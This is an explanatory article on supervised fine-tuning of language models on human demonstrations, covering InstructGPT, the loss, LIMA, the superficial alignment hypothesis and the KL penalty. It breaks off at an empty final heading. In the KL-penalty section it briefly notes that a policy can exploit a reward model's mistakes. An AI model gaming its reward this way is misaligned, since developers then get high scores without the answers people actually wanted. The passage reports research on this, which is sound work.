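# Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and the gap between what labelers write and what users want

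## From predicting text to following instructions

Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations is a stage in training AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers take a language model that has only learned to predict text, collect thousands of requests with answers that paid workers wrote as examples, and train the model to produce answers like those. Most assistants go through this stage before any reinforcement learning. The workers usually do not know who sent a request or why, so they have to guess what that person would count as a good answer.

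### What a base model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage $s$ of $k$ tokens is then the product of these step-by-step probabilities,

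$$p(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. Training adjusts the model so that real text gets a high probability. Most of that text comes from the web: in Dolma, an openly released collection of three trillion tokens, pages from the web archive Common Crawl make up 85.3 percent. A base model is a language model that has had this training and no other. To generate text, a program picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

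Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something to answer. On the web, a question may come before an answer, or before more questions if the page is an exam paper. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave Kahn (2022) an example in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. If someone asks GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may well continue with requests to explain climate change and then the big bang to a six-year-old. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses a pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage". Such a request looks like an item in a list of writing exercises, so the likely next line is another item.

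Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give two more examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story requests in French. Asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four options labelled A to D without choosing one. The team picked these prompts to show the behavior but did not pick among the outputs. GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so a base model can answer questions, but not reliably.

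A base model that responds poorly to a prompt often already has the knowledge it needs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. The model correctly names George W. Bush, but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a plant-variety convention and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training that assistants get, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

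Before such training was common, people got answers out of base models by writing the beginning of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. Ouyang and colleagues list typical prompts. One pastes in an article and adds "Tl;dr:", internet shorthand for a short summary. Another describes a second grader asking what a passage means, and stops where the parent's plain-language version should begin. This works, but the user has to imagine a suitable web page.

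### Users, labelers and demonstrations

A prompt is the text someone gives a model, and the answer is what the model writes in response. A user is someone who sends a prompt to get something they want, such as a story or a fix for some code. A labeler is someone a developer pays to write example answers or to judge the model's. A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that someone wrote to show how the model should respond. For example, a demonstration might pair the moon-landing prompt with three or four sentences about people who flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked around on it and came home.

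Labelers and users are different people. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. It asked them to try to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The labelers could not see where the answer would end up or what the writer planned to do with it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts", so the intention a labeler infers may differ from the user's. The users were customers of OpenAI's API, the paid service through which developers send prompts to its models. Some of those customers were building products for other people, so the final reader of an answer could be someone other than the customer who sent the prompt.

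Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning training set, and customers wrote the other 1,430. OpenAI had little choice at the start, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The labelers therefore made up tasks, some freely and some to match uses described in applications for API access. Their prompts covered fewer distinct tasks than the total suggests, because OpenAI built several prompts from one labeler's instruction by changing the worked examples that went with it. OpenAI released the first model trained on such data for public testing in early 2021, and the instructions that customers then typed into it supplied most of the prompts for the later training steps.

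### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes InstructGPT's three-step pipeline as the standard framework for aligning language models with human preferences.

1. Labelers write demonstrations, and the developer trains the base model on them so that the demonstrated answers become more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and the result is the SFT model.

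2. The developer samples several answers to the same prompt, mostly from SFT models, and labelers rank them. For InstructGPT they ranked between four and nine at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. Every pair in a ranking gives one comparison, a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better, so a ranking of nine answers without ties yields 36 comparisons. The developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The difference between the scores of two answers serves as a prediction of how likely a labeler is to prefer the one over the other.

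3. The SFT model writes new answers to a large set of prompts (about 31,000, all from customers), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model toward answers that score well. A penalty holds it near the SFT model. Nobody writes or judges answers during this step, because the reward model stands in for the labelers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model built from human judgments. Strictly, the term covers only the second and third steps, but many writers use it for all three.

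OpenAI tested the models by asking labelers to compare their answers to prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, both with 175 billion parameters, in about 85 percent of cases. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3.

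Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took little computation compared with training GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), while supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, concludes that the process mainly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had found hard to reach through prompts. Lambert's example of the 2006 president fits that conclusion.

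### Where the method came from

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, applies an old idea from robotics called behavior cloning to text. In behavior cloning, an engineer records a person steering a vehicle or guiding a robot arm, then trains a controller to output the action the person took in each recorded situation. For text, the situation is the prompt plus any part of the answer already written, and the action is the next token.

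Around 2021, several groups used supervised training to teach models to follow instructions. The best-known results are FLAN and T0, two collections of public language datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, with an instruction in ordinary English added to each task. The datasets already included the right answers, so the groups didn't need to hire people to write them. Ouyang and colleagues review this work and report that studies have consistently found that such training improves a model's performance on tasks left out of the training set. The improvement carried over less well to the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent.

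The other two steps come from RLHF, which researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games and began applying to text in 2019. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) came close to the later procedure. The team started with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its writer, and fine-tuned a model to imitate those summaries, holding back about 5 percent of the posts for testing. They then gathered comparisons, trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning against it. Judges preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, but the largest of them kept a clear lead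 after the team corrected for this.

Labelers' standards had already differed from researchers' in the 2019 work on text, where labelers were content with summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labelers closely, answering questions in a shared chat room and checking agreement. Their labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 percent). This was a sensible fix for a project with one task, where the researchers had defined a good summary by their own judgment. InstructGPT kept the close supervision but opened the task to whatever customers chose to type. The researchers could still tell labelers what they thought of an answer, but they knew no better than the labelers what a particular customer wanted.

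The pipeline has grown since then. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert divides the training that follows the base model into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (RLHF and its relatives) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for passing a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Supervised fine-tuning still teaches the format of an answer and provides the foundation for following instructions.

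### Two questions about the first step

It is not obvious why developers should start with imitation. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In both OpenAI projects, labelers also preferred the answers produced after training on comparisons to those produced by imitation alone. A developer could in principle skip the demonstrations and start reinforcement learning from the base model.

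It is also unclear how well a labeler's answer represents what the user wanted. The moon-landing prompt might come from a parent at bedtime, a teacher planning a lesson, or a programmer testing whether a children's app keeps its sentences short. They would want different answers, but the labeler sees one line of text and writes one answer, and the model learns from that. OpenAI's tests do not settle this, because the 85 percent figure measures labelers' preferences. The company got similar results with new labelers who had produced none of the training data, but it had recruited them through the same vendors. Leike told Kahn that customers in the public test also much preferred InstructGPT, which is some evidence from actual users, though the paper includes no measurement of it.

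## How training on demonstrations works

In supervised fine-tuning, the model goes on learning to predict the next token, but the text now consists of demonstrations.

### One training step

A program joins the prompt and the labeler's answer into one sequence of tokens. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023), a report on a family of models from Meta, describes putting a special token between the two parts. Another special token usually marks the end of the answer, so the model can learn when to stop.

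The model then predicts the answer one token at a time, using the labeler's earlier tokens as context rather than its own predictions. If the labeler's answer is "By rocket", the model predicts the second word given "By", even if it gave another first word a higher probability.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the answer. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the standard formula. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ of $k$ tokens, it amounts to

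$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} -\ln p_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_{<i}).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each term is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the labeler wrote. The term is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose a prompt asks how people got to the Moon and the labeler answers "By rocket". The answer is three tokens, counting the end marker. The base model might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The end marker gets the lowest probability because a web page would probably continue after those words. The table shows the loss for these invented numbers and for higher probabilities after some training.

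| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| rocket | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| end marker | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Whole answer | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.432 | 0.839 |

The loss before training is 4.61, or 1.54 per token. The bottom row shows another way to calculate the 4.61, which is to multiply the three probabilities to get 0.01 and then take the negative logarithm.

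For each batch of demonstrations, the program then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so when "By" becomes more likely, the alternatives together become less likely. One of them is "In", although "In a rocket" would have been just as good an answer. The loss doesn't reward good answers that the labeler didn't write, and it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong token would do.

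Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, a practice called masking, so the sum runs over the answer only. The model still reads the prompt, which affects every prediction. Touvron and colleagues masked prompts by setting the loss on their tokens to zero. Without masking, a prompt that contains a 1,000-word article and asks for a 50-word summary would mostly train the model to write articles.

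### InstructGPT's recipe

Ouyang and colleagues trained on InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes over the training set. The largest model used batches of eight demonstrations, so each epoch took roughly 1,600 updates and the full run about 25,000.

The team also measured the loss on demonstrations held out of training, known as the validation loss. It began to rise after the first epoch. Engineers usually stop training at that point, because a rising validation loss suggests overfitting, which means that the model is learning details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Ouyang and colleagues kept going because both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the answers continued to improve. They chose their final SFT models by reward-model score because they had found that it predicted human preferences better than the validation loss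 did.

These 16-epoch models are the SFT models that labelers compared with GPT-3 and InstructGPT. OpenAI trained the models that went on to reinforcement learning for only two epochs at this stage, with 10 percent ordinary pretraining text mixed in. For those models, it did choose settings by the loss, looking for a low loss on both demonstrations and pretraining text.

### What the loss measures

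Validation loss can get worse while answers get better because it measures how well the model predicts one labeler's exact words. Users instead read an answer the model writes itself. Suppose a held-out demonstration says "In a rocket", and several epochs of training cut the model's probability for "In" from 0.3 to 0.02, which raises the loss on that token from 1.2 to 3.9. A human judge will still rate the model higher if it now reliably writes "By rocket" and stops, where it used to ramble.

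Kopiczko and colleagues measured something like this in a model trained for many epochs. Its probabilities on held-out demonstrations became more concentrated, often on tokens that the demonstrations did not contain. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) also found in *LIMA* that perplexity on held-out text rose during training, even as ChatGPT gave the model's answers higher grades. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token (4.64 in the example above, before training). Instead of relying on perplexity, the team picked a version of the model by hand, using 50 test prompts.

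The loss is still useful for choosing some training settings. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) ran about a thousand training runs on four customer datasets at Baseten, a company that trains and hosts models. GPT-5.5 scored a subset of the resulting models. Among runs that differed only in the size of the update steps and the batches, those with a lower validation loss generally scored better (rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88). The loss was less reliable for comparing model families. Before any of this training, Llama models predicted the text of some tasks better than Qwen models of similar size, yet GPT-5.5 scored their answers lower.

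The number of epochs was another exception. At 5,000 examples, the validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose through the eighth, by 40 to 120 percent on the harder tasks, while the judge's scores held steady or rose. This repeats OpenAI's result with much newer models. The team also tested the models on IFEval, which measures how well they follow general instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. One model, trained to handle customer support, fell from 0.78 before training to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight, a decline that a developer would have missed by checking only the score on the trained task.

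The scores on the trained tasks also need some caution, because Baseten revised each training example until it passed the same evaluation that later scored the models. This favors the trained task but does not affect the IFEval results.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Thirteen thousand demonstrations are very few compared with the text a base model was trained on, but they change its behavior a great deal. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the base model can already imitate many kinds of writing, and the demonstrations teach it to write like a helpful assistant.

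If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this with LIMA, a version of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and Reddit stories, wrote another 200, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers kept to one style. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, or roughly one for every two million in the base model's training.

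Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 percent of cases, and at least as good as that of GPT-4, the best model of the time, in 43 percent. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged that 44 met the request, including 25 that were excellent.

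A smaller experiment fits the hypothesis even more closely. LIMA was trained without any conversations, and 45.2 percent of its replies in 10 test conversations were excellent. After the team added 30 example dialogues and retrained the model, that share rose to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model enough to converse about any subject. It is more plausible that the model could already write dialogue and the examples made it do so consistently.

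Zhou and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using a smaller 7-billion-parameter model and questions from Stack Exchange. Training on up to 16 times as many examples did not improve the helpfulness grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers. Filtering out poor answers from the training data raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied prompts worked better than prompts that all asked how to do something.

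*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) compared the token probabilities of a base model and its fine-tuned version at each position in an answer. At most positions, the most probable token was the same for both models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the differences were mainly in stylistic tokens. Lin and colleagues then put a fixed prompt with example answers before every request, without changing the base model's parameters. This method, called URIAL, closed much of the gap to the fine-tuned models. It is a more systematic form of the prompting that people used with GPT-3.

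The share of tokens on which the fine-tuned and base models agree shows how often they differ, but not how much each difference matters. Much of any answer follows from what came before it, so two models can agree on nearly every token and still reach different conclusions. If the fine-tuned model begins an answer with "No" where the base model would have begun with "Yes", the base model may agree with every later token because it is now continuing from "No". One digit can likewise decide whether a calculation is correct.

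### Objections and later tests

LIMA's main results came from people choosing the answer they liked better. LIMA asked them to imagine that they had written the prompt, which put them in much the same position as OpenAI's labelers. They can easily judge tone, layout and relevance, but checking a proof or a piece of code takes longer, and they may miss a mistake that is stated confidently. Relying on these judgments could therefore make style look like most of what a model has to learn.

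*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used tests with definite answers instead. The researchers fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Performance followed a power law in the number of examples, so each doubling of the data brought a similar proportional gain. They found no early plateau like the one Zhou and colleagues had reported, and they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Two of the three researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and so had an interest in the result, but the choice of objective tests is sound.

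*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure the two parts separately. It noted that earlier support for the hypothesis was indirect, because people had inferred that alignment was simple from the fact that simple methods could produce an aligned model. The researchers extracted the superficial part of what a model had learned in alignment, added only that part to the base model, and compared the result with the fully aligned model on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. Some of the difference between the base and aligned models remained, and the researchers concluded that alignment is "not entirely superficial".

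The dispute is partly about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters count it as evidence when a few examples, a good prompt or a change to a few parameters lets a base model do a hard task. Critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert, assume that a model which already has an ability should reach its best performance after very little training, so they count continued improvement as evidence against the hypothesis. Both observations can be true of the same model. For example, a base model might solve a kind of equation one time in five, then four times in five after training on thousands of examples. Whether those examples added an ability or made an existing one reliable depends on how "ability" is defined. The 2026 paper proposes a definition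 based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

### Whether more demonstrations add ability

Kopiczko and colleagues varied the number of different examples a model saw while keeping the amount of training fixed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model, Olmo3-7B, on demonstrations written by other models, with long reasoning before each answer. Every run used the same number of updates. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA). It averaged 17 percent across the tests after seeing 51,200 examples once, and 39 percent after seeing 1,600 examples 32 times. Even with only 400 examples, repeated 128 times, it scored 12 to 26 points higher than with the full set, depending on the test.

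Each smaller set was part of the larger ones, so the model that did worse had seen all 1,600 examples and many more. Missing information therefore cannot explain its lower score. Much of the gap arose because unfinished answers score nothing. After one epoch, the model finished its answer within the 30,000-token limit only 24 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent after 32 epochs. The model needed repetition to learn when to stop reasoning and state a result, which is a matter of format.

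The researchers also sorted one set of demonstrations by whether the final answer was correct. Models trained on the wrong solutions did about as well as models trained on the right ones, and slightly better on the science questions (29.3 versus 23.4 percent after 16 epochs). The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more useful for training. Either way, the models cannot have learned correct answers from them. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may draw out existing abilities more than it adds new ones, though they say they have not found the cause.

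More examples did help when they came from a better source. The team had two models write solutions, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. At the best mix of examples and repetition, quadrupling the amount of training on the larger model's solutions raised the share of problems that Olmo solved in at least one of several attempts from 55.0 to 66.6 percent. The same increase with the smaller model's solutions lowered the share from 54.0 to 49.5 percent.

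O'Neill and colleagues recommend fresh data and about two epochs, whereas Kopiczko and colleagues recommend repeating examples. These recommendations may not conflict, because the two teams used different measures and trained for different purposes. O'Neill and colleagues compared validation losses. Training once on 10,000 examples gave a lower loss than training twice on 5,000, and fresh data gave the lower loss in every comparison of this kind. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise with repetition, but they recommended it because test scores rose as well. They were training models on long reasoning, which has a structure that a model may need many passes to pick up. O'Neill and colleagues were training models for Baseten's customers, who wanted particular jobs done and might later change their instructions.

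Fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations can also make a model worse at other tasks. Each of Baseten's models improved on the task it was trained for, by 0.32 to 0.66 on three of the four tasks, and got worse on all the others, by 0.05 to 0.44. This is roughly what one would expect if demonstrations mainly select a way of responding, because a model trained to give one kind of response will be worse at giving another.

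The number of demonstrations a developer needs therefore depends on what the demonstrations are meant to teach. About a thousand good ones can teach a strong base model the style of an assistant, and a few dozen can add a format such as conversation. LIMA's training set included only 13 examples of how to respond to harmful requests, too few to make the model reliably safe. It still gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. Scores on mathematics and code keep rising with more examples, at least when the examples are good, and current developers use far more than a thousand. The training set for Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, has over two million.

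Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 at 27,540. Its researchers had set aside millions of examples from other sources and got better results from a smaller number that they commissioned themselves. They then compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often about as good, so they decided that labelers' time would be better spent comparing answers than writing more.

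## Why imitation comes before reinforcement learning

Meta could move its labelers from writing answers to comparing them because training on demonstrations had already produced a model whose answers were worth comparing. An SFT model also attracts useful prompts, gives reinforcement learning some good answers to build on, and limits how far later training can move the model. Developers can get some of these benefits in other ways, and too much imitation can make later training less effective.

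### Prompts and answers to compare

Suppose OpenAI had skipped the demonstrations and asked labelers to rank GPT-3's answers to the moon-landing prompt. Several answers would have been lists of further writing exercises. A labeler could pick the better list, but the reward model would learn little from that choice about how to explain the moon landing to a child.

Stiennon and colleagues used supervised models to write the first summaries that their labelers compared. Later batches also included summaries from the model then in training, and the team retrained on all the data collected so far. Ouyang and colleagues describe a similar cycle for InstructGPT. Labelers compare answers from the best current policy (the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer), and the developer uses the results to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most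 of the InstructGPT comparisons still came from SFT models, so the reward model mainly learned to tell apart the kinds of answers that imitation produces.

The early SFT models also gave OpenAI a source of plain instructions, which customers had seldom sent to GPT-3. OpenAI collected these prompts through the Playground, a web page where customers could try models. The page regularly displayed a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The company took at most 200 prompts from each customer and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another.

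These prompts differed from the tasks in public datasets. Labelers classed about 57 percent of them as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent as classification or question answering, which public datasets favor because a program can easily score them. OpenAI would have had trouble learning this from prompts that its own labelers invented. The sample has its own bias, though, because OpenAI left out prompts from customers' products, and people trying out a model on a test page may ask for different things than users of a finished product.

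### Good answers have to come up

Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model writes itself, so a good answer that never comes up gets no boost. If a model gives an acceptable answer with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a base model gives an acceptable answer once in 1,000 tries. Eight samples will include at least one acceptable answer only 0.8 percent of the time. If supervised fine-tuning raises the rate to one in five, eight samples will include one 83 percent of the time. The base model therefore needs far more compute per acceptable answer, because it has to write out each answer before it can be scored.

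A model that picked tokens at random would have almost no chance of producing a good answer. The first LLaMA models choose from 32,000 tokens at each step, so there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token answers. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that such a large set of actions greatly expands the search reinforcement learning has to do. Pretraining makes most of those sequences very improbable, and demonstrations then shift probability from plausible web text toward answers.

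Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for tasks with checkable answers, shows what happens when no good answer comes up. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the values of $A_i$ are 1, −1, −1 and 1. If all four score 0, or all four score 1, none of them differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

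The problem is worst when a program marks each answer only as right or wrong. InstructGPT's reward model gave scores on a continuous scale, so training could still favor the better of two poor answers. But the scores were likely to be reliable only for answers similar to those the labelers had compared.

### A start for the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues describe building the reward model from an SFT model by removing its last layer. That layer normally turns the model's internal representation of the text into token probabilities. They trained the model to output a single number instead. Liu and colleagues write a simple version as

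$$r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the representation of prompt $x$ and answer $y$, a list of 12,288 numbers in the largest GPT-3, and $\eta$ holds one weight for each number. Training on comparisons usually adjusts the rest of the network as well as these weights.

Starting the reward model from an SFT model is convenient but does not seem to matter much. An appendix to the InstructGPT paper reports similar results for reward models that started from GPT-3 without supervised fine-tuning.

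Demonstrations also set the zero point of the reward scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the Reddit users' summaries.

### The SFT model as a reference

A fixed copy of the SFT model stays in use throughout reinforcement learning. The developer trains the policy to earn a high reward while charging it for moving away from that copy. For a prompt $x$, the objective is

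$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT model, and the sums run over all possible answers $y$. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by $\beta$, a number the developer chooses. The final InstructGPT models were also trained with a separate term for predicting pretraining text, which reduced the drop in scores that reinforcement learning had caused on public language tests.

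Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep producing different answers instead of settling on one, and it keeps those answers close to the ones the reward model was trained on. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift away from the SFT model and exploit the reward model's mistakes. The second reason applies less when a program checks the answer, because a correct sum is still correct however unusual the text around it.

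If the policy could take any probabilities at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

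Putting this into the objective cancels the SFT probabilities and leaves

$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is another KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the objective is highest at $\pi^*$.

The best policy multiplies each answer's SFT probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The table applies the formula to four invented answers to the moon-landing prompt.

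| Answer | Reward | SFT probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical account | 0 | 0.699 | 0.456 | 0.211 | 0.004 |
| Plain explanation | 1 | 0.300 | 0.531 | 0.668 | 0.091 |
| Vivid short story | 3 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.122 | 0.905 |
| Illustrated dialogue | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weak enough penalty, the rare story becomes the usual answer. The dialogue has by far the highest reward, but its probability stays at zero because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

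Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so no answer has zero probability, but some are so improbable that this makes little difference. An answer with an SFT probability of one in a billion would need a reward $19.5\beta$ higher than the plain explanation's to become equally likely. The model would also have to produce that answer during training, or reach it gradually. Each update changes which answers the model is likely to sample next, so reinforcement learning can end at an answer the model would almost never have sampled at the start, provided that the answers along the way also score well.

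The formula also shows how a labeler's guess about users can survive reinforcement learning. If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Suppose a model trained on the demonstrations answers the moon-landing prompt as if a parent were asking nine times as often as it answers as if a teacher were. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the best policy will keep the nine-to-one ratio.

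### Starting from a prompt

A prompt with example answers, like the one in URIAL, can also get a base model to imitate an assistant. Askell, Bai and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Before designing any of the tests, two of the researchers quickly wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all. They put these conversations before each request.

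With the prompt, the models more often chose better responses over worse ones in tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models still often avoided harmful behavior. The prompt usually made small models worse at other tasks, but it had little effect on the largest models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues also found that prompting could work better than fine-tuning when there were very few examples.

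A prompt this long takes up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that these models could read at once. Context distillation removes the need for it by training the model to behave as if the prompt were there. For each piece of text $X$, the original model predicts the tokens with the prompt $C$ in front, and a second model learns to match those predictions without the prompt by minimizing the KL divergence between $P(X\mid C)$ and its own predictions. At each position, the second model learns from a probability for every token in the vocabulary, rather than from the one correct token used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues found that context distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the 14 conversations themselves.

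In 2022, Anthropic started from a context-distilled model and went on to comparisons and reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on thousands of human demonstrations. A developer can therefore do without a large set of demonstrations, but the model still imitates an assistant that two people invented. Askell and colleagues saw a limit in this approach because a prompted model may only blend behavior found in its training text. For example, it might give the impression that it can book a flight because an assistant in that text could.

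A prompt cannot always replace demonstrations. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt still did worse than the SFT model. To write that prompt, two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for good text to put before the instructions, and the team used the version that the reward model scored highest.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without demonstrations. Programs checked its answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The model became much better at these problems, but its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

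DeepSeek took a different route with R1, a second model it released at the same time. According to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small, carefully chosen set of long worked solutions, often called a cold start, and then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It sampled many answers from the resulting model, used the best ones for another round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

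R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to solve checkable problems without demonstrations. The base model had a good chance of producing some correct answers from the start, and the checker could recognize them in any style. But the checker did not measure whether a person could follow the reasoning, and a few good examples are a direct way to teach a model to write readable reasoning. The result is less informative about requests such as the moon-landing prompt, where no program can determine which explanation is best. A reward model for such requests depends on the answers that labelers have compared, so the developer still needs a source of reasonable answers.

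### When the reward stays at zero

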